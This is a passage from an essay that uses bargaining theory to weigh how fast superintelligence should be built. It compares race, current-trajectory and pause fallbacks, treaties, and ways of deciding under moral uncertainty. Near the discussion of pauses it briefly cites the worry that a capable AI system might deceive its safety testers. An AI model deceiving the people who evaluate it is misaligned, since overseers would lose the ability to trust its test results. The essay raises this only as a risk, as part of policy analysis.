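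On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the US president. As Gan describes it, each company is to have internal controls on its models, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model it would not slow the race, since a company would gain as much as before from arriving early. It could still reduce the risk if it led to more safety work. If every company raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, even though the companies would also race faster. Adding a common rule on pace would lower it to about 4%.

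This evidence fits the current trajectory as the fallback better than an unrestrained race. Developers still do safety work they could skip, and at least one has halted training after an accident. But the evidence offers little support for a slower fallback, because the promises to hold back depend on what rivals do, and the one agreement the companies signed together leaves each free to choose its own speed.

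### The fallback moves while people bargain

Even a good prediction of the fallback may be out of date before the talks end. Suppose that audits under a voluntary accord cut the risk of a launch in year 3 of the worked example from 18% to 16%. The fallback would improve for both sides, but the Nash date would move from 4.1 years to 3.6. Humanity's chance of a long future under the agreement would fall from 86.7% to 86.0%, because people alive now would have less to fear from a failure to agree and would accept less delay. Longtermists who expect a treaty might therefore lose slightly from voluntary precautions, though the precautions are well worth having if they expect the talks to fail.

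The fallback also gets closer as time passes. Suppose the talks last two years, and in the meantime developers do only the safety work they would have done anyway. The parties then bargain over a launch that is one year away. The Nash date is still about four years from the original start, so the launch date alone doesn't show any harm from the delay. But the risk at launch is 15.0%, compared with 13.0% if they had agreed at once, because they lost two years of the full safety programme.

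New competitors could also change the prediction. They make the race in Gan's model more dangerous, so if a treaty is based on the present number of developers, a newcomer may alter everyone's fallback. The treaty could include a rule for updating the date, but each side would then have a reason to argue for whatever forecast helps it.

### Changing the default on purpose

Someone who controls the agenda can go further and choose the default. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied a proposer who makes voters one take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the voters reject it, policy goes to a reversion point set by existing rules.

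In a simple example, a school board wants the largest budget it can get. The deciding voter's ideal budget is $100 million, and she dislikes a shortfall as much as an excess of the same size. If rejection would leave the schools with $80 million, she will accept anything up to $120 million. If it would leave them with $40 million, she will accept up to $160 million. A worse default for the voter therefore gives the board a bigger budget. The voter gains nothing in either case, because the board proposes the most she will accept, which leaves her only as well off as the default would.

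In the worked example, suppose one side can make a single final offer and the other can only accept or refuse it. The table shows the resulting launch date, in years from now.

| Fallback | Nash date | Longtermists make the offer | Living people's side makes the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild race | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Current trajectory | 4.1 | 7.1 | 0.9 |
| Wasteful race | 4.1 | 12.5 | 0.7 |
| Fifty-year pause | 25 | 29 | 17 |
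| Permanent halt | 5.8 | 29 | 0.7 |

Replacing the current trajectory with a wasteful race as the fallback leaves the Nash date unchanged, but if longtermists make the offer, the date moves from 7.1 to 12.5 years. When one side makes the offer, only the other side's fallback affects the date, as long as the proposer still prefers its own offer to the default. Longtermists making the offer would therefore get a later launch if the default were the reckless race they most want to avoid. If the side representing living people made the offer, it would also gain slightly from the change.

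A legislature could shift the fallback by letting its safety rules lapse shortly before the vote, or by writing a law that halts development on a certain day unless lawmakers approve a plan. Unlike the threats in Nash's theory, neither move requires anyone to promise to do damage. Whoever drafts such a clause may influence the launch date more than the people who later negotiate it.

The proposer's power depends on the offer being final. If voters can amend it, or expect a better one after they refuse, the situation is closer to Rubinstein's alternating-offers model. A proposer can also misjudge what the voters will accept. If longtermists made a wasteful race the default and then asked for slightly too much delay, voters would refuse, and the result would be an immediate launch with a 30% risk.

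### Settling before anyone knows the fallback

The parties might not know whether a race, the current trajectory or a pause would follow if talks fail. They could wait to find out and then bargain, or settle now using the average of the possible fallbacks. Youngsub Chun and William Thomson (1990) examined which bargaining rules make settling now at least as good for every party as waiting.

Suppose the current trajectory and the fifty-year pause are equally likely to be the fallback. If the parties wait to learn which it is, they will agree to launch in 4.1 years in the first case and about 25 in the second. On average, living people then get 932 expected life-years and humanity has a 91.4% chance of a long future. If they bargain now, the average fallback is worth 749 life-years and an 88.4% chance, and the Nash launch date is about 13 years away. That gives living people roughly 970 life-years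 and humanity a 93.7% chance. Both sides do better than by waiting because each gains more from a single date in the middle than from a gamble between an early launch and a late one.

In the worked example, no date was acceptable under both of these fallbacks. Uncertainty about which fallback is the true one makes an agreement possible, but one side would prefer either fallback to a launch in year 13 if it knew that fallback was true. The deal must therefore bind both sides before they find out.

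Even when both sides could gain from settling early, a given rule may not produce a date that benefits both. Suppose instead that the mild race and the wasteful race are equally likely. Waiting gives living people 1,112 life-years on average and humanity an 84.2% chance. The Nash date for the average fallback is 3.4 years, which gives humanity 85.7% but living people only 1,109 life-years, so living people's side would rather wait. A launch in 2.9 years would be slightly better for both sides than waiting.

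Chun and Thomson showed that, under some further conditions, rules that always pass their test must fix the ratio between the sides' gains regardless of the fallback. Unless such a rule gives all the gains to one side, it needs a common unit to measure both sides' gains, as the egalitarian solution does. The Nash solution passes a weaker version of the test, which covers only cases where the frontier is straight between the possible agreements. In those cases, it gives each side the same expected utility from settling as from waiting. The frontier for pace is not straight, so negotiators who want to settle early should check that their date is better for both sides than waiting.

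All these figures depend on the parties agreeing on the probabilities. If each side is sure of a different fallback, there is no shared average to use as the disagreement point.

### Should a forecast about developers bind one person's moral views?

For an agent who is uncertain between the two views, the case for a predicted fallback is weaker. The best argument for it is the earlier point that if she gives no advice, development may continue on its current trajectory, so she doesn't have to invent a fallback.

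But a predicted fallback makes her compromise depend on facts that seem to have no bearing on how much weight each view deserves. If the prediction is the mild race, the launch can come no later than 1.4 years from now, even if she has 99% credence in longtermism and could secure a launch in year 29. Her less credible view would almost alone determine the compromise, because impatient developers would have produced the outcome it favors if she had said nothing. If those developers became more reckless, making the race the wasteful one, the limit would move to 12.5 years, even though her moral views had not changed and the later dates had been available to her all along.

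Facts about developers matter to her mostly because they determine what she can achieve. Someone who runs a single AI company cannot choose the outcome of a common rule, and if her rivals would race whatever she did, many of the dates in the worked example are out of her reach. She should therefore use a forecast of what rivals will do to rule options out of the feasible set. To use it as the fallback as well, she would need a further reason to think that each view is entitled to at least what the developers would have given it.

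## A pause as the fallback

The fallback can also be based on what people are entitled to do, rather than on what developers would do if talks failed. Someone who believes that nobody has the right to launch superintelligence without an agreement will treat a pause as the fallback, even if they expect a race. The argument for this view has three premises: imposing a risk of death on everyone requires their consent, a launch is irreversible while waiting is not, and not building superintelligence is doing nothing.

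### Consent to a risk of death

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a drawbridge that has begun to lift. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks his passengers, whereas AI companies have asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

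In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on risks from powerful technologies, launched a public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports building it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described the signatories as scientists and other public figures. In a US poll reported in Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), 64% wanted to wait for scientific agreement on safety, and only 5% supported the present lack of regulation. The poll shows support for waiting, but not how long people would wait if it delayed cures for their own families.

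Häggström asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He does not require every individual to agree, because he accepts that a veto for each person would amount to a ban on any project that affects many people. He also cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who thinks that anything weaker than an individual veto should not be called informed consent, because it leaves individuals unable to opt out. Requiring only democratic consent supports a pause until enough voters agree. An election in one country would still leave most of the people at risk without a vote.

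The premise can't cover every risk either. Häggström notes that even crossing a street has a minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe. Some level of risk must be low enough that nobody needs to ask, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has put his limit for extinction from AI at 2%. Häggström doesn't give a number, but he thinks the present risk is in double digits and far above any limit he would accept. Anyone who sets such a limit has to weigh the risk of a launch against its benefits, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

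*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a legal version of the argument, treating the right to life as a ground for an international duty to regulate AI. It also quotes a UNESCO recommendation that encourages states to use AI to improve health and protect that right. Both people who might die in a failed launch and people who will die without a cure can appeal to the right to life.

The consent premise also raises a problem for an agent who is uncertain between the two moral views, because neither view, as modelled here, gives any weight to consent. A duty to obtain it would come from a third view. If she finds that view plausible, she can give it some credence and let it bargain with the others. Making it the fallback instead could give it great influence over the launch date, even if she thinks it is probably wrong.

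### Deaths during the wait

Bostrom replies that the baseline is not safe, because about 170,000 people die every day. He thinks launching superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease than like Russian roulette. The operation could kill the patient at once, but the disease will kill him if he does nothing. He could wait for a more skilful surgeon, but he might die first.

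Both analogies assume much of what is in dispute. The taxi passengers are healthy and would save five minutes, while the heart patient is dying and could gain years. The patient also chooses for himself, whereas a launch would affect everyone, including those who refused. Bostrom's analogy is therefore a good answer to the claim that waiting is safe, but not to the demand for consent.

People who die during a pause haven't consented to it either. A defender of the pause can answer that killing is worse than failing to save. If a cure comes too late, the disease kills the patient, whereas developers would be responsible for deaths from a failed launch. But a ban does more than withhold help, since it stops other people from giving it. Someone who holds back a surgeon at gunpoint seems to share the blame for the patient's death. Still, few would object to stopping a surgeon whose operation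 might kill everyone else in the hospital.

Bostrom's worked example also exaggerates the harm that a short pause would do to living people, because his model puts too many of their deaths early. It uses a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which gives the right average of 40 remaining years. But his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. With a rate of 0.8%, living people would do best under his stopping rule to wait until the risk fell to about 6%, which takes about 11 years in the worked example instead of eight months. The best date would be somewhat earlier than this, because today's population will die at a faster rate as it ages.

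Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a worldwide halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), reply differently. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, part of the book's online supplement, they accept that if superintelligence could save lives, people would die because of a delay. But they expect superintelligence to kill those same people. This argument is convincing if catastrophe is nearly certain, as they believe. At the 20% risk in the worked example, though, most of the people a launch might save would survive the launch.

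### What waiting can and cannot undo

Yudkowsky and Soares also think humanity's choice is between rushing to superintelligence and taking the time to do the job properly, not between having it now and never having it. If we wait a year and regret it, we can launch then, but nobody could reverse a launch that killed everyone.

For longtermists, the claim that waiting is reversible is nearly right. In the worked example, a year of waiting adds only a 0.1% chance that humanity dies out before the launch. On the person-affecting view, however, waiting is irreversible for everyone who dies in the meantime. If an agent uncertain between the two views makes a pause the fallback because waiting is reversible, it has already sided with longtermism on one of the main points in dispute.

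The utilities already include the finality of a launch, since both E(t) and L(t) treat a catastrophe as the end. If the agent also chose a pause as the fallback because a launch is final, she would count that finality twice.

The worked example leaves out the chance to learn how dangerous a system is before launching it. Bostrom models this separately, assuming that nobody knows whether the risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between. Each time safety work cuts the risk by a fifth, researchers run a test, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait longer if it keeps failing. This usually means launching within a year or two, unless the system was very risky to begin with. So living people also have some reason to keep their options open, but this supports a pause whose length depends on the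 evidence rather than one of fifty years.

### Whether a pause is doing nothing

Supporters of a pause sometimes describe it as an ordinary precaution. The AI researcher Stuart Russell, who signed the October statement, said it was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. On this reading, the developer of a dangerous technology has to show that it is safe, and development stays paused until then.

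But the decades-long halt that Yudkowsky and Soares sketch in *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* would require governments to stop the production of advanced AI chips, inspect large data centres and restrict research on better algorithms. Yudkowsky and Soares think inspectors could find every relevant data centre as long as training a leading model takes more than 100,000 chips, partly because a site that large uses about as much electricity as a small city. They also warn that enforcement gets harder every month as chips spread and algorithms improve.

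A worldwide pause makes little sense as a forecast of what would happen if talks failed. It would itself require an agreement, which would be harder to reach than agreement on many of the launch dates under discussion.

Defenders can reply that an outcome can be the default even if it needs enforcement. If two people can't agree on the sale of a house, the owner keeps it, and the police will remove a buyer who moves in anyway. But "no sale" is the default because the owner has a right to the house. A pause would be the default in the same sense only if people had a right not to be exposed to the risk of a launch. The claim that a pause is doing nothing therefore adds little to the argument about consent.

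Real parties could also make a pause the fallback by agreeing to it first and bargaining over the launch afterwards. The AI Futures Project has proposed a similar arrangement called Plan A. As *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres in the meantime. According to the paper's own analysis, such an agreement holds only while each country still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other.

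The first agreement would have its own fallback, though, and the side that wants an early launch could foresee how a pause would affect later bargaining. In the worked example, bargaining with a fifty-year pause as the fallback leads to a launch in about 25 years, which gives living people 761 expected life-years. They would get 1,068 on the current trajectory, so their representatives should refuse the pause. They would have less to fear from a pause with an early end date, or one that they could leave.

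Arms control treaties have included time limits and withdrawal rights. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. It had a 15-year limit, with a possible five-year extension, and either side could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. A similar right to withdraw would make an AI treaty easier to sign, but it would also make the pause a weaker fallback, since a party could threaten to return to the race.

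### Pauses that outlast their purpose

A pause may also last much longer than its supporters intend. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany announced a three-month moratorium affecting its older nuclear reactors, and it later phased out nuclear power altogether. But biologists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on certain experiments with recombinant DNA.

Bostrom suggests two ways in which a temporary AI pause could become permanent. The people in charge might keep postponing the launch, like a swimmer who has resolved to enter cold water but puts it off each time the moment comes. It could also happen without weakness of will, if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy and so have decades to live and a personal interest in waiting. By the time the launch date arrives, a new generation with the same interest will be in charge.

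A pause with safety conditions could also be hard to end because nobody may be able to show that the conditions hold. Häggström argues that current safety tests can't show this, because no finite number of tests covers every situation and a capable system might deceive its testers. If governments demand proof, they may wait for decades or longer.

One reply is that a long pause is more likely to collapse than to last forever. As computing gets cheaper, inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller projects, and governments might abandon the pause before they accepted that much surveillance. Arms control gives this some support. The Soviet Union collapsed before its 1991 treaty with the United States ran out, and Russia suspended its participation in a successor treaty before it expired. Bostrom also expects competition to prevent endless postponement in most cases. He worries more about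 a single dominant developer, or an international body with wide discretion over timing. Strict enforcement therefore makes a pause less likely to collapse but more likely to become permanent.

Even a small chance that the pause never ends would change the bargain. Suppose both sides put that chance at 10% for a fifty-year pause. The fallback then gives humanity an 85.5% chance of a long future instead of 95.0%, and living people 390 life-years instead of 429. Longtermists would accept a launch in just over three years, when before they would have refused any launch before year 17. The Nash date moves from about 25 years to 15.5. Launch dates from just over three years to about seven also become acceptable under both this fallback and the current trajectory.

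### The kind of pause changes the fallback

*A bounded pause* has a fixed end, but its value depends on what happens during and after it. A real pause might slow safety research, which the worked example assumes continues at full speed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would restrict research that contributes to frontier AI, though as narrowly as possible. A pause that began well before the finished system existed would also delay the stage when safety work probably goes fastest. If risk fell by 3.5% a year instead of 10% during the fifty-year pause, the Nash date would be 20 years instead of 25. Chip production and algorithms might also keep improving, so lifting the pause could cause a sudden and more dangerous jump in capabilities.

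*A pause until safety conditions are met* has no fixed end. The October statement and the draft treaty both propose this kind of pause. The next table assumes that the condition is a maximum risk at launch, that everyone can measure the risk, and that the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year.

| Maximum risk allowed | Launch (years from now) | Expected life-years | Chance of a long future |
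|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 | 1,075 | 89.4% |
| 5% | 13.2 | 968 | 93.8% |
| 2% | 21.9 | 811 | 95.9% |
| 1% | 28.4 | 701 | 96.2% |
| 0.1% | 50.3 | 426 | 95.0% |

The first four dates lie between the two sides' preferred dates, so whoever sets the maximum risk at one of the corresponding levels also chooses the launch date. A limit of 0.1% is almost the same as the fifty-year pause, and both sides would gain by relaxing it.

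The limit also has to cover the total risk. Häggström warns against applying a figure such as Aaronson's 2% separately to each new model, because the risks add up. After 35 launches with a 2% risk each, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive.

*A permanent halt* would be a disaster for longtermists too, because it would give up most of what they value about the future. According to Bostrom, even Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a treaty of unlimited duration, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. With a fallback this bad for both sides, the Nash date in the worked example was only 5.8 years. Anyone who hopes a pause default will lead to a late launch should therefore specify how the pause ends.

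### What a veto would do

Suppose two real parties could each block any launch. The side representing living people wants to launch after eight months, so a veto would be of little use to it. Longtermists would most like to launch in year 29. If safety research continued, they could refuse every earlier date and lose nothing. In year 29 they would consent, and the launch would go ahead.

This is much later than the 5.8 years that the Nash solution gives when the fallback is a permanent halt. But longtermists wouldn't want to refuse forever, and with a veto they don't have to threaten to, because they can just refuse for now.

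A veto would therefore remove the longtermists' reason to bargain over the date, but it would give the other side a reason to pay for safety research. If the risk fell by 50% a year instead of 10%, the longtermists' preferred date would move from 29 years away to 7. The veto resembles Häggström's demand that developers show a system's risk is small before they deploy it.

The result would be different if the halt also stopped safety research, as a strict ban on AI research might. Longtermists would then gain nothing from waiting and would have some reason to settle. They would still be in less of a hurry, because each year of waiting would carry only a 0.1% risk of extinction, while living people would continue to die.

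The person-affecting side could demand its own veto over delay, arguing that nobody may postpone a cure without the consent of those who will die waiting for it. In the worked example, this veto would lead to a launch after eight months. The two vetoes can't coexist, because on any day when a launch is possible and the sides disagree, either the launch happens or it doesn't. For the same reason, an agent who is uncertain between the two moral views can't give both a veto. If she gives longtermism a veto over any launch, she will wait 29 years even if she thinks longtermism is probably false.

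## Fallbacks built from the views themselves

If an agent can't give both views a veto and doesn't want developers' plans to settle a question between her own moral beliefs, she can try to build the fallback from the views themselves, using only how each view values the options and how much credence she gives it. Such a fallback doesn't describe what would happen if talks between real parties failed, so they could use it only if they first agreed to treat it as a fair starting point.

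### The candidates

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest three kinds of fallback:

- The worst-of-each point, which they call the anti-utopia point, pairs the views' lowest utilities. In the worked example these came from the Pareto frontier, but the agent could also count everything she could do.
- The random-dictator point is a lottery in which each view gets its favourite option with probability equal to its credence.
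- An external default does not depend on how the views value the options. It might be doing nothing, or doing whatever would be best if morality were left aside.

The external default is hard to apply to pace. People disagree about whether doing nothing means a pause or the current trajectory, and the non-moral alternative brings in facts that seem irrelevant. Suppose a government adviser's non-moral aim is to live as long as possible. In the worked example, she would do best with an immediate launch if she had ten years left, and with a launch in about four years if she had sixty. With these fallbacks, her age would largely settle a dispute between her moral views. The Nash date would be 0.9 years if she were the older adviser. It would be four years if she were the younger one, because a four-year wait with full safety work is already efficient.

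Greaves and Cotton-Barratt softened their tentative verdict against bargaining in the version published in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* in 2024, where they call it an open question whether bargaining is better or worse than one way of adding up the views' valuations. They still left the choice of fallback open. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (2025), Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant cite several candidates from the published version and propose a different one.

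### Options that nobody would choose

An option that is worse for everyone than some alternative should not affect the choice among the rest. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this with a grant-maker, Abdullah, who is unsure whether all sentient creatures matter morally or only humans. Four applicants ask him for money, and their proposals have these values:

| Proposal | If all sentient creatures matter | If only humans matter |
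|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease that harms people and some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Testing random chemicals on rats to study migraine | −50 | 0 |

The rat experiments are worse than cash transfers on both views, so Abdullah should decide as if nobody had proposed them. Whether he does depends on the fallback. Suppose he has equal credence in the two views and uses the Nash solution. If he sets the fallback at each view's worst outcome among the proposals on the Pareto frontier, it is (10, 0), and disease eradication wins with a product of gains of 5 × 9 = 45. If he uses each view's worst outcome among all four proposals, the fallback is (−50, 0), and cash transfers win with a product of 600 against 585 for eradication. Including the rat experiments therefore changes the winner, even though he was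 never going to fund them. The change is also worse for the view that most objects to the experiments, since that view prefers eradication to cash transfers.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that this is a reason to measure the worst of each only on the frontier. For pace, the worst-of-each point on the frontier leads to a launch in 10.6 years. If the agent also includes a permanent halt among her options, the point falls to 40 life-years and zero, and the Nash date becomes 5.8 years. Both views reject the halt, yet including it would bring the launch forward by almost five years. The random-dictator point also avoids this problem, because a view's favourite option is never worse on both views than some alternative.

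Even when we consider only the frontier, removing options that wouldn't have been chosen can change the answer. Suppose a law rules out any launch after year 20. Nobody was going to choose a date between 20 and 29 years, but year 20 is now the longtermist favourite, and living people's worst outcome on the frontier improves from 692 to 844 life-years. The Nash date moves from 10.6 years to 8.6. With the lottery as the fallback, it moves to 8.8. Nash's independence axiom doesn't prevent this, because it assumes that the fallback stays the same when options are removed, and here the fallback changes.

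Giving a little credence to a view that opposes any launch can make an early launch more likely. Suppose the agent gives 1% credence to a third view, on which humanity should never build superintelligence and every launch date is equally bad, and divides the other 99% equally between the original two. A permanent halt is now the best option on one view, so it lies on the frontier, and the worst-of-each point again includes 40 life-years and zero. The weighted Nash solution is then a 1% chance of a permanent halt and a 99% chance of a launch in 5.8 years.

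With the random-dictator point, the same 1% view affects the outcome in proportion to its credence. The chance of a permanent halt is just over 1%, and otherwise the launch still happens at 10.6 years. An agent who gives a little credence to many moral views therefore has a strong reason to prefer the random-dictator point, since the worst-of-each point doesn't depend on how likely each view is.

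### Bargaining in the shadow of a lottery

The lottery is also central to the parliamentary approach to moral uncertainty, which Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 and developed with Toby Ord. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes an imaginary parliament to which each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The delegates negotiate and then vote. If 30% of them vote for an option, it has a 30% chance of winning.

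This voting rule, called proportional chances voting, differs from a random dictatorship because the delegates can agree beforehand to vote for a compromise. If they make no deals, each votes for its own theory's favourite and the result is the random-dictator point. A majority has reason to make concessions even to a small minority, because every vote the minority casts for an option the majority dreads gives that option some chance of winning. Under ordinary majority voting, a theory with 51% of the delegates could ignore the others.

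Newberry and Ord don't want the agent to act on an option that only a few delegates support. They therefore imagine that the delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, while the agent takes the option with the most votes. Real legislators would eventually notice that there is no lottery, but the agent can stipulate that her imaginary delegates don't.

In the worked example with equal credences, the obvious deal for the parliament is to launch in 10.6 years. This gives living people 107 more expected life-years than the lottery and raises humanity's chance of a long future by 3.7 percentage points. If every delegate votes for that date, the parliament doesn't have to hold the lottery.

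The chance of an early launch still affects the bargain, because longtermists will make concessions to avoid it. But the lottery contains only dates that are best according to one of the views, and both views oppose launching without safety work, so it excludes the reckless launches that made the wasteful race so bad for both sides. If the initial risk were 50%, the early half of the lottery would be much later, at 9.4 years away, because that would be the best date for living people.

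Credence has more influence with this fallback than with the current trajectory, as the Nash dates below show (in years from now).

| Credence in the person-affecting view | Random-dictator point | Worst-of-each point | Current trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 5.0 | 6.9 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 10.6 | 10.6 | 4.1 |
| 25% | 18.1 | 15.1 | 5.4 |

With the lottery, credence counts twice because it affects both the fallback and the division of the gains from agreement. Whether that is a fault depends on how much an agent wants her launch date to follow her moral credences.

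### At least as good as the lottery

An agent could also use the lottery as a test for agreements without making it the fallback, rejecting any agreement that left a view worse off than the lottery would. For two sides with equal weight, bargaining theorists call a version of this condition midpoint domination. In the worked example, with equal credences, launch dates from 5.9 to 16.6 years pass this test. The Nash date with the current trajectory as the fallback, 4.1 years, fails because longtermists would do better with the lottery. The Nash date with the fifty-year pause as the fallback, about 25 years, fails because living people would do better with the lottery.

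For two views, a Nash agreement measured from the worst-of-each point on the frontier always passes. Suppose the agreement gives the views gains of x₁ and x₂ over that point, and some other feasible outcome would give them g₁ and g₂. Then

p₁g₁/x₁ + p₂g₂/x₂ ≤ 1

If the left side were greater than 1, mixing in a small chance of the other outcome would raise the weighted Nash product, so the agreement would not maximize it. If the other outcome is view 1's favourite, view 1 gets its largest possible gain, G₁, and view 2 gets its worst outcome on the frontier, so g₂ is zero. The inequality then becomes x₁ ≥ p₁G₁, where p₁G₁ is view 1's gain from the lottery. The same argument works for view 2.

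This guarantee can fail with three or more views, because one view may rate another's favourite option fairly highly. The lottery can then be worth more to that view than its credence times its own largest gain. An agent with several moral views who wants to pass the test would do better to use the lottery as the fallback.

### When no compromise is available

The lottery is harder to accept when the agent has only two options. In the undated slides *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves uses the random-dictator point as the fallback and considers someone with 90% credence that eating meat is permissible and slightly preferable, and 10% credence that it is seriously wrong. Any change from the lottery helps one view only by hurting the other, so the Nash solution is the lottery itself. The person then eats meat with 90% probability, however wrong it is under the second view.

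Suppose the only options were an immediate launch and a permanent ban, and the two views favoured different ones. An agent with 90% credence in the view that favoured launching would launch with 90% probability. The worst-of-each point gives the same result, since Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that, with two options, the Nash solution from that point is the credence-weighted lottery. Taking the option with the most votes avoids the gamble, but then the option favoured by a view with 51% credence always wins. The imagined lottery protects a minority only if its delegates have a compromise to support.

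Greaves also mentions a technical problem, which arises if the agent gives any credence to a view on which all options are equally good. That view can never gain anything, so every agreement has a Nash product of zero and the method gives almost no guidance. The agent could leave such a view out of the bargain, but she would need a reason for treating it differently from a view on which the options differ only very slightly in value.

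### Giving each view a share of the resources

A donor can avoid lotteries by dividing her money. Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* considers a donor torn between a theory that favours global health charities and one that favours future generations. One plausible proposal is that if she has 60% credence in the first theory, she should give 60% of her donations to global health. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) describes the bargaining version, in which an imaginary agent for each theory receives a share of the donor's resources in proportion to her credence in that theory.

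Kaczmarek and colleagues develop this into their Moral Marketplace Theory, in which each view owns its share and may spend it as it likes. Two views make a deal only if both prefer it to acting alone, so the fallback is the outcome in which each view spends its share on its favourite project. The theory uses the Nash solution without credence weights because credence has already determined each view's share.

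Acting alone can waste everything. In their example, a donor called Jane divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism, which favours creating happy people, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is gravely wrong. One half of her money would go to a fertility programme and the other half to contraception, and the two would cancel out. Both views also see some value in malaria nets. Let f, c and m be the fractions of her money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria nets. The two views value her donations at

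10f − 10c + 3m and −10f + 10c + 3m

If each view spends its half alone, both expressions equal zero. If all the money goes to malaria nets, both equal 3. The Nash product is then 9, the highest possible, so Jane should fund only the nets.

A philanthropist who wants to influence the pace of AI development could be in the same position. Suppose her longtermist share pays for a campaign to delay the launch and her person-affecting share pays for an equally effective campaign to bring it forward. The campaigns cancel out, and development stays on its current trajectory, with a launch in year 3 at a risk of 18%. If the combined budget could instead pay for safety research that lowered the risk to 17%, that would be better on both views, because living people would gain about 13 expected life-years and humanity's chance of a long future would rise by one percentage point.

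The example shows that the resource-share fallback requires a forecast. The philanthropist has to predict how AI development would go without her two opposing campaigns before she can predict what they would achieve. If the campaigns cancelled out and a wasteful race was coming anyway, her fallback would be that race. If she had 75% credence in the person-affecting view, the campaign for faster development would outspend the other, and her fallback would be a launch slightly earlier than the one she had forecast. The method suits a donor who has only a small influence on AI development.

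It doesn't directly suit someone who can choose the launch date. A company can split its computing power equally between safety research and building more capable models, but it can't launch the same system in eight months for one moral view and in year 29 for the other. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest two ways to handle indivisible choices. One is a lottery in which each view's chance of deciding equals its credence, and the views may make deals before the draw. For a launch date, this fallback is the same as the random-dictator point. Without credence weights in the Nash product, it gives launch dates of 6.6, 10.6 and 15.5 years for 75%, 50% and 25% credence in the person-affecting view, a narrower spread than when credence also weights the product.

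In the other, the views bargain in the same way, but if they can't agree on a single option, the agent takes the option that was most likely to win the draw. Kaczmarek and colleagues leave open which is better, reporting that one of them finds it plausible to randomise over pushing a man in front of a trolley to save two others, while another finds it wildly unattractive.

For real parties, the marketplace analogy also makes the fallback a prediction of what they would do without an agreement. States and companies already own computing power, and their shares were not set by how likely their moral views are to be true. If each party uses its computing power as it likes, the result may be a race.

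### Dividing control over the launch date

Another approach treats the views as players in a game over the available options and uses the outcome as the fallback. Binois, Habbal and Picheny (2021), in *A game theoretic perspective on Bayesian multi-objective optimization*, describe this method for engineering problems in which one design has to satisfy several conflicting aims, with each aim treated as a player. The usual fallback for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution in such problems is the point that combines the worst value of each aim found on the frontier. The alternative is to divide control of the design among the players, each making its best choice given the others' choices. The resulting equilibrium becomes the fallback, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is then used to find an efficient improvement on it.

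To apply this to pace, suppose the longest wait under discussion is 29 years and the agent gives a representative of each view control over half of it. Each representative chooses how many years of delay to add, from zero to 14.5, and the launch happens after the two delays combined. The longtermist representative adds all 14.5 years, because humanity's chances rise until year 29. The representative of living people adds none. Neither can do better by changing only their own choice, so the equilibrium is a launch in 14.5 years with full safety work.

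That date is already on the Pareto frontier, so there is nothing left to bargain over. It also depends on the limit the agent set. If the longest wait under discussion had been fifty years, each view would have controlled 25 of them, and the launch would have come in year 25. The agent could instead let one view choose the date and the other choose how much safety work to do. Both views favour full safety work, so whichever view controlled the date would get its preferred date, either eight months or 29 years.

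Binois and colleagues warn that an arbitrary division can have unpredictable effects, and they consider the equilibrium a non-arbitrary fallback only once the players have agreed on a relevant division. Some engineering problems may have a relevant division, but a dispute between two moral views about a single date doesn't. Agreeing on who controls which years of delay would be much the same as agreeing on the date.

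Binois and colleagues also describe a simpler method, in which each player states the worst result it would accept and these limits become the fallback. If the agent required at least 1,000 life-years for living people and at least a 90% chance of a long future, the Nash date would be 9.2 years. This might be a reasonable way to use her judgement, but small changes in the limits would move the date, and she would need a separate argument for the limits she chose.

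### Pace alone or together with other issues

All these methods need a list of options, and the agent has to decide how much to include. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. It arose earlier in their case of an agent who could make two decisions separately or together.

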